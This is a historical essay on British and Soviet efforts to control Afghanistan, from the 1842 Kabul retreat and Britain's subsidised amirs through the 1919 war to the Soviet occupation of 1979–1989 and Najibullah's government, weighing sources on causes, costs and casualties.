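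The army was destroyed, but more of the Indians survived than the legend of a lone rider suggests. Nobody knows how many. Lady Sale heard that 400 men of one of Shuja's regiments had gone back to Kabul on the second day. Some Indian soldiers and camp followers reached Jalalabad, and Afghans sold several hundred soldiers in Kabul's slave markets.

### Why the occupation collapsed

Bad command probably explains why the Kabul garrison died. Nott's troops in Kandahar and Sale's in Jalalabad belonged to the same army and served the same unpopular king, but they held out. Kaye also believed that a faster march in the first days would have saved much of the column, since cold killed more people than the Afghans did.

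The claim that a few hundred men could have stopped the rising on 2 November is less certain. British officers had a motive to blame Elphinstone, who died in April 1842. Some of Kaye's evidence comes from chiefs who spoke to a British officer after a second British army had retaken Kabul, when it was in their interest to say that they would have sided with the British if anyone had acted decisively. Even so, several witnesses support the claim, and the chiefs who planned the attack stayed at home until the afternoon.

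But Elphinstone did not cause the revolt. Malcolm Yapp's *The Revolutions of 1841–2 in Afghanistan* (1964) describes a series of risings that began with the Ghilzais at the end of September, then spread to Kabul, the Kohistan district north of it, Ghazni and eventually Kandahar. Kaye, too, doubted that the attack on Burnes was part of a general plan, since Macnaghten and a large body of troops would have left if the rebels had waited a few more days.

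The subsidy cut fits the timing very well, and it led to the closing of the road Kabul depended on for help. But other Ghilzais and groups in the south had already revolted in 1840 and early 1841, before the cut. The British had also lost allies by failing to pay them at all. According to Dalrymple, two religious leaders in Kohistan, Mir Masjidi and Mir Haji, turned against Dost Mohammad in 1839 in return for promised bribes, then rebelled a year later because the money had still not come. Mir Masjidi was about to surrender when British troops attacked his fort and massacred his family.

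The cut was one of several threats to the Afghan elite. Yapp argues that the British seriously endangered the chiefs' position by reforming the old system, in which chiefs held land and allowances in return for supplying cavalry. Prices also rose.

Many Afghans who lost no subsidy also had reasons to hate the occupation. British officers had affairs with Afghan women, and complaints achieved nothing. The British were building houses, laying out gardens and bringing their wives to Kabul, which suggested that they meant to stay. In March 1842, after the garrison had gone, a judge in Kabul had a woman and her lover stoned to death for murdering her husband. According to a report that Yapp quotes, people welcomed the sentence and said they would never have got such justice under the British.

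The career of Aminullah Khan Logari suggests that Afghans objected more to the British than to Shuja. He was a longtime supporter of Shuja's family. A British officer insulted him, and he lost his lands after refusing to pay higher taxes, so he became one of the main leaders of the rising. After the British army was destroyed, he went back to serving Shuja. The rebels had also offered Shuja the leadership of the rising, but he refused.

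Shuja stayed in the Bala Hissar for three months after the British troops had marched away, by playing the factions off against one another. By February it looked as if he might keep his throne. His godson murdered him on 5 April, apparently because Shuja had favoured a rival family. Kaye wrote that Shuja had no hold on his people's affections, and that may well be true, but his position was not hopeless if he could last that long without British troops. He might have done better if they had left in 1839, as Macnaghten came close to admitting.

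The disaster was not inevitable. A competent general with Sale's brigade at hand could perhaps have put down the rising, and the Ghilzais might have kept the road open if Britain had continued their old payment. But Britain would still have been spending £1.25 million a year to support a king who could not yet rule alone, and the government in London, which wanted to leave, would have had to approve the spending.

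### Back to Kabul, and out again

The British lost Ghazni in March 1842, but in April the besieged troops at Jalalabad came out and beat Akbar's army on their own. General George Pollock, who had fought in Nepal and knew more about mountain warfare than most, forced his way through the Khyber Pass with a fresh army from India and arrived soon afterwards. In September he defeated Akbar at Tezin, on the route of the retreat, and entered Kabul. Nott marched up from Kandahar and joined him.

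The British recovered their captives, and on 9 October they blew up Kabul's Great Bazaar, where Afghans had displayed Macnaghten's body. Plunder and rape followed. The National Army Museum calls the destruction pointless revenge. It did nothing to help Britain hold the country, which those in charge did not intend to do. The army left on 12 October because the Company had decided that an occupation would require too many men and too much money. The historian Surjit Mansingh, whom Cartwright quotes, estimates that the whole war cost £15 million and took 20,000 lives.

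Shuja's son Fatteh Jang abdicated after five months on the throne, when he learned that the British would not stay to protect him. His brother Shahpur lasted less than a month. Akbar took Kabul back, and his father, whom the British had quietly released, returned from India in the spring of 1843.

Britain had gone to war to remove Dost Mohammad, but it later gained his cooperation without keeping a garrison in Kabul. He made a treaty with the British in 1855, later accepted a subsidy from them, and was mostly friendly until he died in 1863.

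## British influence through a paid amir, 1878–1919

Dost Mohammad's son Sher Ali ruled for most of the fifteen years after 1863, and the British mostly left him alone. In July 1878 a Russian diplomatic mission arrived in Kabul uninvited. Lord Lytton, the Viceroy of India, insisted that Sher Ali receive a British mission too, but Afghan troops turned it back at the Khyber Pass in September. Lytton hoped to install a permanent British representative, or resident, in Kabul. The National Army Museum's *Second Afghan War* describes residents as a cheap way for British India to control the foreign relations of buffer states. Lytton issued an ultimatum that expired on 20 November, and British forces crossed the border the next day.

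### The second war

About 40,000 men advanced by three routes: through the Bolan Pass to Kandahar, through the Khyber Pass, and up the Kurram valley. An Afghan force of 18,000 with 11 guns blocked the Kurram column at Peiwar Kotal. General Frederick Roberts, who commanded the column, feigned a frontal attack, led Gurkhas and other troops around the position at night, and captured all the guns. Sher Ali went north to ask for Russian help, did not get it, and died in February 1879.

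His son Yakub Khan signed the Treaty of Gandamak on 26 May 1879, agreeing to follow British advice in foreign relations and to accept a British mission in Kabul. The later articles, printed in Qatar Digital Library's *A collection of treaties, engagements and sanads relating to India* (1933), put the border districts of Kurram, Pishin and Sibi under British administration, with any surplus revenue going to the amir. Britain also kept control of the Khyber and Michni passes and of relations with the tribes around them. In return, Britain promised Yakub support against foreign attack and a subsidy of 600,000 rupees a year.

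Sir Louis Cavagnari, who had signed the treaty for Britain, reached Kabul as envoy in July. On 3 September unpaid Afghan soldiers from Herat came to his residency and demanded their wages from the British. When Cavagnari refused, they and a crowd from the city set fire to the building and killed him and almost everyone with him, about 200 people by the museum's count.

Roberts took Kabul in October and put up a gallows in the ruins of the residency. Yakub abdicated. In December about 50,000 tribesmen attacked Roberts's 7,000 men, who had withdrawn to the Sherpur camp outside the city. Roberts had beaten off the attack by Christmas Eve. The British had been in a similar position in late 1841, but this time the camp was defensible and the general was competent. The different outcome is further evidence that bad command destroyed the first Kabul garrison.

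After winning at Sherpur, the British still had no one to hand the country to. They decided to split it, and made Kandahar a separate principality under another Sher Ali, a member of the ruling clan. Yakub's brother Ayub Khan, who held Herat, wanted Kandahar too. On 27 July 1880 he overwhelmed a British force at Maiwand, killing nearly 1,000 of about 2,500 soldiers. Many servants and drivers also died. The official return in The London Gazette lists 14 soldiers and 107 followers killed from a single battery of horse artillery. The survivors fled to Kandahar, and Ayub besieged it. Roberts marched about 300 miles from Kabul in 20 days and routed him outside the city on 1 September.

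### Losses from battle and disease

Fighting killed about 1,850 soldiers on the British side, including those who later died of wounds. Disease killed more than 8,000, over four-fifths of the total.

Both figures are probably too low. FIBIwiki's *Annex 2*, part of a biographical register of the British who served in the war, explains that official casualty lists left out most deaths from illness, and that some regiments hardly kept records. One regiment of more than a thousand men has no deaths on its medal roll, which the register calls virtually impossible. Another recorded three deaths and omitted 50 to 60 from cholera. The cholera epidemic hit the army in spring and early summer 1879, just as the first campaign was ending in victory. The war cost between £17 million and £20 million, about three times the original estimate.

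### The bargain with Abdur Rahman

Abdur Rahman Khan, Sher Ali's nephew, had long lived in exile in Russian territory. In early 1880 he crossed into northern Afghanistan and won over most of its chiefs. British officials opened talks with him despite his Russian connections, because he looked more likely than anyone else to hold Kabul. They recognised him as amir on 22 July, five days before Maiwand.

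Britain made its agreement with the amir by letter rather than formal treaty. Lepel Griffin, the chief British political officer, met him at the end of July and gave him the letter, dated 1 August 1880, which a minister later read out in Parliament. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, under its terms the amir could have "no political relations with any foreign Power" except Britain. If another state attacked him without provocation, Britain would help as far as it thought necessary, provided he had followed its advice on foreign affairs. Britain also kept the passes and the border districts.

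In exchange, the British gave up their demand for a resident, over which they had gone to war, and accepted a Muslim agent from India instead. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Afghan Treaty of 1905* explains that they also promised to stay out of the country's internal affairs. This was a very limited form of indirect rule, covering only foreign policy.

Ministers were vague about the deal in public. In August 1883 J. K. Cross, the under-secretary for India, told the Commons that no document recorded the understanding. His answer was wrong, since he himself read out the letter in April 1885.

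The fate of Kandahar shows how much the choice of ruler mattered. The British had tried to divide the country by backing a separate ruler there, but the Government of India concluded that he could not survive without British troops, which it could not keep in the city indefinitely. It pensioned him off and offered the province to Abdur Rahman, who hesitated because he was short of arms and transport. The last British troops left in April 1881. Ayub seized the city that summer, but in September Abdur Rahman's army defeated him and went on to occupy Herat. This reunited the country within six months of the British departure.

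### What Britain paid

From 1883 Britain paid Abdur Rahman twelve lakhs of rupees a year, double what it had promised Yakub. Lord Kimberley, the Secretary of State for India, told the Lords that the money was for the amir personally, to pay his troops and defend his territory (Hansard, August 1883). Britain paid it in monthly instalments of one lakh and had not committed to any fixed period.

Hansard's *Afghanistan the subsidy to the Ameer* lists 1,500 rifles, 1,000 carbines and almost a million cartridges that the amir received between 1882 and August 1883. This was less generous than it sounds. The rifles were muzzle-loaders, which the British army had already replaced with breech-loaders, but they were still useful against villagers.

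In 1893 Britain raised the subsidy to eighteen lakhs of rupees and let the amir buy and import munitions freely. The Spectator's *Sir Mortimer Durand has arrived in Peshawur safe and whole* gave the increase as from £120,000 to £180,000, and called the money invaluable to the amir because it paid for a standing army "independent of the clans". Those figures use an old rate of ten rupees to the pound. By 1893 silver had fallen so far that eighteen lakhs were worth only about £110,000 in London.

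### The Durand Line

The larger subsidy was part of a border agreement that Sir Mortimer Durand, the Indian government's foreign secretary, signed with the amir in Kabul on 12 November 1893. Each side promised not to interfere beyond a line on an attached map. Abdur Rahman gave up his claims to Swat, Bajaur, Chitral and most of Waziristan, and kept the Asmar and Birmal areas. British and Afghan commissioners marked most of the line on the ground between 1894 and 1896, but not a stretch near the Khyber.

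Afghan insurgents later found refuge among the Pashtuns on the far side of the line. Afghan governments since the 1940s have disputed that it is an international border, and the agreement's wording partly supports them. The preamble in South Asia Terrorism Portal's *Agreement between Amir Abdur Rahman Khan and Sir Henry Mortimer Durand* describes the aim as fixing "spheres of influence", which is not the same as dividing sovereign territory. But the first article calls the line the frontier of the amir's dominions, and his successors accepted it in 1905 and 1919.

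### How the amir subdued the country

Abdur Rahman used his army mostly against other Afghans. The Ghilzais, whose eastern tribes had closed the road to Kabul in 1841, rebelled in 1886 after he taxed them more heavily and cut the privileges of their clergy. He crushed them by 1887 and deported thousands of Pashtun families to the north, where they were a minority among Uzbeks and Tajiks and depended on his protection. In 1888 he defeated his cousin Ishaq Khan, who governed the north and had claimed the throne.

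The Hazaras, who had largely governed themselves, suffered most. They rose against the amir's garrisons and taxes several times between 1888 and 1893. Because they were Shia, the amir could present the campaign against them as a holy war and call out Sunni tribesmen alongside his regular troops. His forces massacred people, sold captives as slaves and gave Hazara land and pastures to Pashtuns. Many survivors fled to Iran or British India. By some modern estimates, he killed or drove out between half and 62 percent of the Hazaras in the region. Nobody had counted them beforehand, so these percentages are guesswork, but the dead probably numbered in the tens of thousands.

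His last conquest was Kafiristan, the mountain region in the east whose people followed a pre-Islamic religion. An Afghan army attacked in the winter of 1895–96, when snow blocked many of the ways out. It took the valleys in about three months, although they are very difficult for troops to move through. The army destroyed shrines, killed or displaced many of the inhabitants and forced the rest to convert to Islam. The region became known as Nuristan, "land of light".

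Terrain alone therefore cannot explain why foreign armies failed to control Afghanistan. Abdur Rahman had several advantages over them. He was a Muslim and an Afghan, he could set one community against another with promises of land and loot, and he was not going to leave. He was also willing to use terror on a scale that would have caused trouble for a British government at home. No neighbouring state was arming the rebels. Russia and Britain both found him useful as amir, and the British were paying for his troops.

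His control depended on spies, hostages and executions, and his successors had far less of it. But he broke the resistance of communities that no government in Kabul had ruled directly before.

### The 1919 war and the end of British control

Abdur Rahman died in 1901, and Britain renewed the arrangement with his son Habibullah in 1905. During the First World War a German and Ottoman mission went to Kabul to persuade Habibullah to attack India, but he stayed neutral. An assassin killed him in February 1919, and his son Amanullah took the throne and told the Viceroy that his government was "independent and free".

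Amanullah's position at home was shaky because neither the public nor the army believed he had punished the right people for the murder. He sent money and ammunition to the frontier tribes, declared a holy war and moved troops to the border, where fighting began on 3 May. Britain was weaker in the region than usual because many Indian soldiers were still in Europe waiting to go home.

Britain still assembled a very large force. An official reply to complaints about medical care, summarised in *Charges of Medical Breakdown* (1919), reported cholera in 95 British and 1,374 Indian personnel, or 0.59 and 0.88 percent of those employed, respectively. These percentages imply that more than 170,000 people were employed for about a month of fighting.

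British troops had occupied Dakka, on the Afghan side of the Khyber, by 13 May. The Royal Air Force bombed Jalalabad on 19, 20 and 24 May, and a single large bomber attacked Kabul on the 24th. Amanullah's letter proposing an armistice arrived on 28 May. The timing has encouraged historians to give the aircraft much of the credit, and King's Collections' *The Third Afghan War (1919)* calls the use of air power decisive. The bombing probably did hurry the amir, who could not protect his capital, but he was also under pressure on the ground. By then the British had taken the border fort at Spin Baldak and driven the Afghans out of Arnawai, near Chitral.

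The British, for their part, lost many of their militiamen. The Khyber Rifles, a militia they had raised from local Pashtuns, defected. Most of the militiamen in Waziristan, including those in its Tochi valley, deserted after the British evacuated posts there.

The Treaty of Rawalpindi, signed on 8 August 1919, looks punitive. Britain stopped the subsidy, ended the right to import arms through India and made Afghanistan accept the existing frontier. It also confiscated the arrears of Habibullah's subsidy. According to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Peace with Afghanistan* (1919), he had left this money with the Indian government, and it ran to eight figures in rupees, or at least five years' subsidy. This suggests that Habibullah did not badly need the money by then.

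The more important concession was in a letter attached to the treaty, in which Sir Hamilton Grant, the chief British negotiator, wrote that the two documents left Afghanistan "officially free and independent", as Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Afghan Treaty of 1921* records. The British did not publish the letter with the treaty. An Afghan mission reached Moscow that October, and in February 1921 Amanullah's government signed a treaty with Soviet Russia, the kind of agreement with Russia that Britain had been trying to prevent since the 1830s.

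### Whether the arrangement worked

The policy can be considered a success because Britain wanted little from Afghanistan and paid little for it. Russia never occupied the country, and Britain fought no war with the Afghan state between 1881 and 1919. Habibullah's neutrality in the First World War was very valuable to Britain, as India sent more than a million men overseas. The subsidy came to less than 60 million rupees over the whole period, or about £6 million even at the old exchange rate, roughly a third of the cost of the Second Anglo-Afghan War.

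There are good reasons to doubt how well the arrangement served Britain. Griffin, who had negotiated the deal, reportedly said by 1883 that the amir was no friendlier than his predecessors, although the prime minister, William Gladstone, rejected this view. Abdur Rahman dealt directly with Iran, the Ottomans and Germany despite the agreement, and wrote pamphlets calling for holy war against both Britain and Russia. It is also unclear how much he did to keep the Russians out. When they seized the Panjdeh oasis on his north-western border in 1885, the threat of war with Britain restrained them, but they kept the oasis. Besides the subsidy, Britain had to pay to police the frontier, where a large tribal rising in 1897 forced it into another expensive campaign.

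Britain also bears some responsibility for what the amir did with its money. It was paying for his troops while they enslaved Hazaras, and its promise not to interfere gave it a convenient reason to do nothing.

On balance the arrangement was a success for Britain, though not for many of the amir's subjects. It fits the definition of holding a country better than anything else the three modern invaders achieved, because most Afghans obeyed a ruler Britain had accepted, at a price Britain was content to pay. Britain had little choice of ruler, however, since Abdur Rahman already controlled the north when the British recognised him. It could make a later amir keep to the bargain only by going to war again, and in 1919 it decided that control of Afghan foreign policy was not worth another war.

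The second war is much harder to defend. Sher Ali had asked Britain for a firm guarantee against Russia in 1873, and he objected above all to a British resident. Lytton might have obtained something close to the 1880 terms from him without an invasion if he had not insisted on a resident.

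## The Soviet war and the government it left behind, 1979–1992

For more than half a century after the treaty of 1921, Afghanistan gave the Soviet Union little trouble. Its governments stayed neutral, took aid from both sides in the Cold War and sent many army officers to Moscow for training. On 27 April 1978 a group of those officers overthrew the president, Mohammad Daoud. They killed him and 18 members of his family, according to New Lines Magazine's *What the CIA Did (and Didn't Do) in Soviet-Occupied Afghanistan*. They handed power to a small communist party, the People's Democratic Party of Afghanistan.

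The party had two factions that hated each other. Khalq ("Masses"), mostly rural Pashtuns, followed Nur Mohammad Taraki and his deputy, Hafizullah Amin. Parcham ("Banner"), more urban and more ethnically mixed, followed Babrak Karmal. Khalq won the power struggle and reportedly killed some 3,500 Parcham members, according to the American military analyst Lester Grau in *Breaking Contact Without Leaving Chaos*.

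Taraki's government set out to redistribute land, change the position of women and break up the old social order in the villages. It also jailed, tortured and executed tens of thousands of people, including many of the religious and tribal leaders through whom earlier governments had dealt with the countryside. Revolts broke out in most regions. The rebels called themselves mujahideen, fighters in a holy war. Most were local men, who at first attacked district centres and looted the armouries. Soldiers deserted in large numbers. By the end of 1979 the army had less than half of its authorised 90,000 men, according to Grau and Michael Gress in their edited translation of the Russian General Staff's *The Soviet-Afghan War* (2002).

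### The Politburo refuses to send troops

The most dangerous revolt came in March 1979 in Herat, where most of the army division guarding the city joined the rebels. The government bombed Herat and took it back. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told his colleagues during the fighting that more than a thousand people had died. New Lines Magazine puts the final toll as high as 25,000.

The Politburo, the small committee that ran the Soviet Communist Party and the state, discussed Herat for three days. The Wilson Center's *Transcript of CPSU CC Politburo Discussions on Afghanistan* (1979) shows that members leaned towards intervention on 17 March. Gromyko said "under no circumstances may we lose Afghanistan", and the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, had two plans ready for sending troops.

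By the next day they had turned against the idea. The premier, Alexei Kosygin, had telephoned Taraki, who let slip that almost nobody supported his government. Taraki wanted Soviet Tajiks to put on Afghan uniforms and crew his tanks, but Kosygin told him that foreign reporters would recognize them at once. Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet security service, the KGB, said that only Soviet bayonets could save the revolution and that using them was out of the question.

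Gromyko now warned that an invasion would mean Soviet soldiers shooting at the Afghan people. He also expected it to wreck relations with the West, an arms treaty and a planned summit with President Carter. Leonid Brezhnev, the ailing general secretary, complained that the Afghan army was falling apart "and we are supposed to wage the war for them". The Politburo agreed to send free weapons, 100,000 tons of grain and more advisers, but no combat troops.

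These men had foreseen much of what later went wrong. Ignorance of the risks therefore cannot explain why they invaded nine months later.

### Why they invaded after all

In September 1979 Amin seized power after a shootout at the palace in Kabul, and on 8 October his men murdered Taraki. Brezhnev, who had embraced Taraki in Moscow only weeks before, was upset by the killing. On 27 October Amin met alone for forty minutes with Archer Blood, the acting head of the American embassy. Blood expected little to come of the meeting, but the National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, identifies it as one of the two events that most alarmed Soviet leaders.

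In early December 1979, Andropov warned Brezhnev that Amin might turn to the West to protect his power (*Personal memorandum Andropov to Brezhnev*, 1979). Afghan exiles around Karmal were planning to overthrow Amin and had asked about Soviet help. Andropov thought the two Soviet battalions already in Kabul would be enough, with more troops near the border as a precaution. Ustinov insisted on sending 75,000 men, over the objections of his senior generals.

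On 8 December Andropov and Ustinov told Brezhnev that the United States might station missiles in Afghanistan. Four days later the Politburo approved their "measures" in a handwritten resolution that referred to the country only as "A" (reproduced by the Wilson Center as *CC CPSU Politburo Resolution # 176/125*, 1979). There was no debate this time. Kosygin, who had led the opposition in March, was in hospital, and Gromyko had given up on relations with Washington.

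Soviet leaders intervened in Afghanistan because they were afraid of losing a client on their own border. Many people in the West believed that Moscow was trying to gain a port on the Indian Ocean, but the National Security Archive finds no support for this in the Soviet papers, and the leaders had little reason to hide such a plan from one another in top-secret documents. Rodric Braithwaite, a former British ambassador to Moscow, concludes in *Afgantsy* (2011), which the Archive quotes, that the leaders "slithered towards a military intervention" because they could think of nothing better.

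The operation went very well. A battalion of Soviet Central Asian commandos, dressed as Afghan soldiers, was already helping to guard President Amin. On 27 December Soviet special forces stormed his palace and killed him, and Moscow put Karmal in his place.

Soviet planners modeled the invasion on those of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. They planned for Soviet troops to garrison the cities and airfields while the Afghan army did the fighting, and expected most of the troops to go home within two or three years. But Afghanistan was already in a civil war, and capturing the government gave the Soviet army control of little beyond the cities.

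### Guarding the roads and sweeping the valleys

The Soviet force, the 40th Army, had between 90,000 and 120,000 men for most of the war and about 124,000 at its peak. Most of them did guard duty. By Grau's figures, only 30 of the army's 93 combat battalions were available for offensive operations when the withdrawal began in 1988. The others protected cities, airfields, factories and roads, above all the road from the Soviet border through the Salang tunnel to Kabul, which carried much of the army's and the capital's supplies.

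The mujahideen ambushed convoys on these roads throughout the war. *The Cobra and the Mongoose* (Kunkle, 2023) describes how six attack helicopters often flew in a figure of eight ahead of a column to look for ambushers.

The Soviet army attacked mainly by sweeping areas where it believed the guerrillas were based. Artillery and aircraft pinned the guerrillas down, sometimes for a whole day, while helicopters landed troops behind them to block their escape. Other troops then advanced from the front to trap them. The army had about 60 helicopters in Afghanistan during the invasion, 300 by 1981 and 500 to 600 by January 1983. Kunkle considers the helicopter units the only Soviet combat units that performed efficiently early in the war, and the mujahideen feared helicopters more than anything else. But the helicopters needed two to nine hours of maintenance for each hour of flight, and the Soviets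 lost 333 of them, according to official Russian figures.

The 40th Army also scattered acoustic and seismic sensors that could detect guerrillas moving about 20 kilometres from its positions, and directed artillery at the guerrillas they detected. Theodore Mataxis, a retired American general who helped the mujahideen during the war, called the combination devastating. But in his foreword to the General Staff study, he describes how the guerrillas learned to dodge Soviet attacks and work around the technology.

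The fighting in the Panjshir valley, north-east of Kabul, shows how little lasting control the Soviet army gained from its sweeps. The valley opens close to the Salang road, and its commander, Ahmad Shah Massoud, used it as a base for attacks on convoys. The Soviet army launched about nine offensives there between 1980 and 1985. In the May 1982 offensive, some 12,000 Soviet and Afghan troops took the valley floor but later left most of it.

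In 1983 the Soviets agreed a truce with Massoud, which both sides used to rebuild their forces. They attacked the Panjshir valley again in April 1984, but Massoud had good informers in Kabul and had already moved most of the inhabitants out. This time Soviet garrisons stayed on the valley floor for four years. They held the ground around their posts, while Massoud's men worked from the side valleys and expanded their organisation across the north-east. In January 1989 the departing Soviet army still had to pay him for safe passage.

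### The emptying of the countryside

From 1980 to 1985 the Soviet army tried to deprive the guerrillas of food and shelter by making rural areas unlivable. According to Grau and Gress, troops and aircraft destroyed crops and irrigation works, bombed villages and granaries, mined pastures and machine-gunned herds. Soldiers also swept through villages to conscript young men. After 1985 the army concentrated on the guerrillas' supply bases instead.

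About 5.5 million people, a third of the pre-war population, fled abroad, mostly to Pakistan and Iran. Another two million left their homes but stayed in the country. Their departure hurt the mujahideen, who in many places could no longer live off the villages and had to carry in food as well as ammunition. In response, they set up supply depots inside Afghanistan.

Nobody knows how many Afghans died. Grau and Gress give a reported figure of 1.3 million, New Lines Magazine gives two million, and some estimates are below one million. A United Nations report, which New Lines cites, counted 33,000 civilian deaths in the first nine months of 1985, the bloodiest year of the war. Even at that rate throughout the Soviet occupation, the total would be about 400,000. The UN certainly missed many deaths and did not count fighters, but the highest totals probably also depend on large numbers of people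 dying from hunger and disease.

Soviet deaths are also disputed, though much less. The government of Mikhail Gorbachev, who became general secretary in 1985, announced 13,833 dead from the 40th Army, and later Russian counts that include the KGB and other services come to about 15,000. Grau and Gress believe the real number was about 26,000. The 40th Army destroyed most of its records around the time it left, so their claim is hard to check. By any of these counts, dozens of Afghans died for every Soviet soldier.

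### Why the sweeps did not produce control

In November 1986, according to the Wilson Center's *CPSU CC Politburo Meeting Minutes (excerpt)* (1986), Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev told the Politburo that Soviet soldiers had at some point occupied every piece of land in Afghanistan, yet rebels still held most of the territory. "We have lost the battle for the Afghan people," he said. The army had carried out every military task it had faced, but the government lacked the authority in the provinces to build on those results.

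Other officials gave numbers that fit his account. The Afghan party leader Najibullah said the Kabul government controlled only 8,000 of some 31,000 to 35,000 villages (The Moscow Times, 2019). Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet diplomat, told the same Politburo meeting that five million of Afghanistan's 18 million people lived under the government, three million of them in cities.

Vorontsov also reported that peasants in government areas were in some ways worse off than those in rebel areas, where smugglers brought in basic goods from Pakistan. Some even got their supplies from the rebels. Villagers who sided with Kabul therefore took a serious risk for very little in return.

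The Soviet plan relied on the Afghan army to stay behind after each sweep and protect such people. By the late 1980s the army had 132,000 men on paper, but Grau puts its real strength at about 52,000, with more than 32,000 deserting every year. Gromyko complained that it lost as many men to desertion as it gained by conscription. General Boris Gromov, the last commander of the 40th Army, thought that many Afghan soldiers held back because they expected the war to end one day and leave them to face the consequences alone. If he was right, better training would not have helped much, because holding back made sense for anyone who doubted that the Soviets would stay.

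The Afghan government's fear of coups weakened its forces further. The defence ministry, the interior ministry and the secret police (Khad) each had their own troops, usually in the same towns so that they could watch one another. No commander could give orders to another ministry's men, even on a joint mission.

The Soviet force was also small for the job, at about seven soldiers for every thousand people in the pre-war population. Grau cites a recommended ratio of ten government troops for each guerrilla. At the end of 1988 the Soviets estimated 173,000 guerrillas, against 302,000 men on paper in the three Afghan forces. Adding the 100,000 Soviet soldiers present when the withdrawal began brings the ratio to only a little over two to one. The ten-to-one ratio is a rule of thumb, and fewer than half of those guerrillas were full-time fighters, but even a generous count leaves the Soviets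 and their allies well short of it.

A much larger army might have garrisoned more valleys, but it would have been difficult to supply through the Salang tunnel, and the Politburo never seriously tried to send one. According to Akhromeyev, the 50,000 Soviet troops assigned to closing the border could not block all the routes from Pakistan.

In a study for the US Army's Combat Studies Institute, Matthews gives the Soviets more credit for flexibility than most writers do. The Soviets launched nation-building programmes that American officers who later served in Afghanistan would have recognised. But many Soviet commanders had prepared for a fast armoured war in Europe or China, and had no interest in a broader campaign to win support for the government.

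### What harsh methods achieved

Few modern armies have treated a rural population as brutally as the Soviet 40th Army did, and for most of the war the Soviet press could not report freely on it. The resistance still outlasted the army, which is strong evidence against the general claim that occupations fail because the occupier is too restrained.

Soviet brutality had some military effect, and Grau thinks the Soviets came close to breaking the mujahideen in 1985. But many peasants took up arms because Soviet aircraft had bombed their villages, and the brutality drove millions of people across the border, where the resistance parties could organise them. Abdur Rahman's terror had worked better, but no foreign state was supplying the communities he used it against.

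The Soviets showed no reluctance to kill Afghans, but they did hold back in other ways. They never deployed a force of half a million men, as the United States had in Vietnam, and they did not invade Pakistan. Someone who believes that restraint lost the war could point to either decision.

### The decision to leave

Soviet leaders began looking for a way out soon after sending the troops. In 1983 Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev the year before, chaired a discussion of the subject, recorded in the Bukovsky Archive's *Withdrawal from Afghanistan* (2016). But the leaders worried that a failure would damage Moscow's standing among communist and Third World governments. They were also old and ill. Brezhnev, Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko all died in office between November 1982 and March 1985, when Gorbachev took over.

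According to Grau, Gorbachev gave the army one year to make the military approach work. Grau and Gress are more cautious in the General Staff study, saying that someone else may have ordered the 1985 escalation. The fighting was at its worst that year but did not bring victory. In October 1985, almost a year before the mujahideen fired their first American Stinger missiles, the Politburo decided to speed up the withdrawal while keeping Afghanistan friendly. Gorbachev made this intention public at a party congress in February 1986, and in May Moscow replaced Karmal, who drank and got little done, with Najibullah, the ruthless head of Khad.

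At a Politburo meeting on 13 November 1986, Gorbachev feared that everyone was getting used to the war, according to notes by his adviser Chernyaev (1986) in *Politburo on Afghanistan*. He said that without a new approach, Soviet troops would be fighting for another 20 or 30 years. He wanted half of them out in 1987 and the rest in 1988.

Gromyko admitted that Soviet leaders had underestimated the difficulties when they agreed to give military support, and he proposed a neutral Afghanistan as the goal. After seven years of war, he was ready to settle for roughly the neutrality the country had before the 1978 coup.

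Nobody at the meeting spoke of a military defeat. Akhromeyev thought the army could keep the situation as it was, but that the war would then go on for a long time. This supports Barfield's view that the Soviets chose to leave, though the guerrillas had made sure that staying would only prolong the stalemate.

The main withdrawal did not start for another eighteen months. Najibullah made a good impression in Moscow, but the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, warned that some of Najibullah's own leadership did not support him, according to the Wilson Center's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 21-22 January 1987 (Excerpt)* (1987). A month later, Gorbachev and his advisers were still debating whether to pull out, according to the Wilson Center's *Notes from Politburo Meeting, 26 February 1987 (Excerpt)* (1987). Gorbachev also wanted an agreement that would stop Pakistan and the United States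 from supplying the rebels, but never really got one.

Pakistan and the Kabul government signed the Geneva Accords on 14 April 1988, with the United States and the Soviet Union as guarantors. The mujahideen took no part in the talks. Pakistan promised not to let them use its territory but broke the promise. Moscow could keep arming Kabul, and Washington made clear that it would keep arming the mujahideen until Moscow stopped.

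### The Soviet army goes home

The first phase of the withdrawal, from 15 May to 15 August 1988, took about 50,000 soldiers out of the country. The Jalalabad garrison left first. Its soldiers repaired the barracks, made up the beds with clean linen and slept outside the night before the handover to keep them clean. They left ammunition, fuel and food for three months, and the Afghan corps commander signed for everything. By that afternoon his troops had stripped the buildings, taking even the doors and window frames, and the Soviet furniture was on sale in the city's shops. A few days later the commander told Najibullah that the three-month reserve had never existed and asked for urgent supplies, and after that the 40th Army filmed its handovers.

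Najibullah tried hard to keep some Soviet troops. He asked for 20,000 volunteers to hold Kabul's airfield and the road to the border, and the withdrawal stopped for the last two months of 1988 while the two governments argued. The Politburo kept to the withdrawal deadline, although it was still considering five alternative scenarios on 24 January 1989, three weeks beforehand, according to the Bukovsky Archive's *Leave Afghanistan* (2016).

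The Soviet army had paid Massoud not to attack its retreating columns, and he had kept the agreement. Najibullah protested because he saw Massoud as one of his most dangerous enemies, and the defence ministry in Moscow ordered Gromov to break the truce. From 23 to 25 January, Soviet aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Massoud's men, who had come out into the open because of the agreement. By then more than half of the remaining Soviet troops had left safely. Grau concludes that the attack did not help the withdrawal and was meant to help Najibullah afterwards. On 15 February 1989, Gromov walked across the bridge into the Soviet Union, the last soldier of the 40th Army to leave.

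### Najibullah on his own

Many observers expected Najibullah's government to fall within months. In March 1989 the mujahideen, encouraged by Pakistan, attacked Jalalabad, which they wanted as the capital of a rival government. They outnumbered the defenders at many of the posts around the city and took several early on. But they were used to ambushes and raids, and had little experience of assaulting a fortified city defended by tanks, aircraft and artillery. Some of them also killed soldiers who had surrendered, which gave the rest of the garrison a strong reason to fight on. The government held the city, and by the summer its troops had driven the attackers back.

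More than 32,000 soldiers a year deserted from the Afghan government's army while the Soviets were there. After the Soviets withdrew, the army fought better at Jalalabad, partly because its soldiers had no one else to rely on and could expect no mercy if they lost. Many guerrillas had joined the war to fight the Soviets and went home once the Soviets left. Grau notes that these guerrillas cared little who governed in Kabul.

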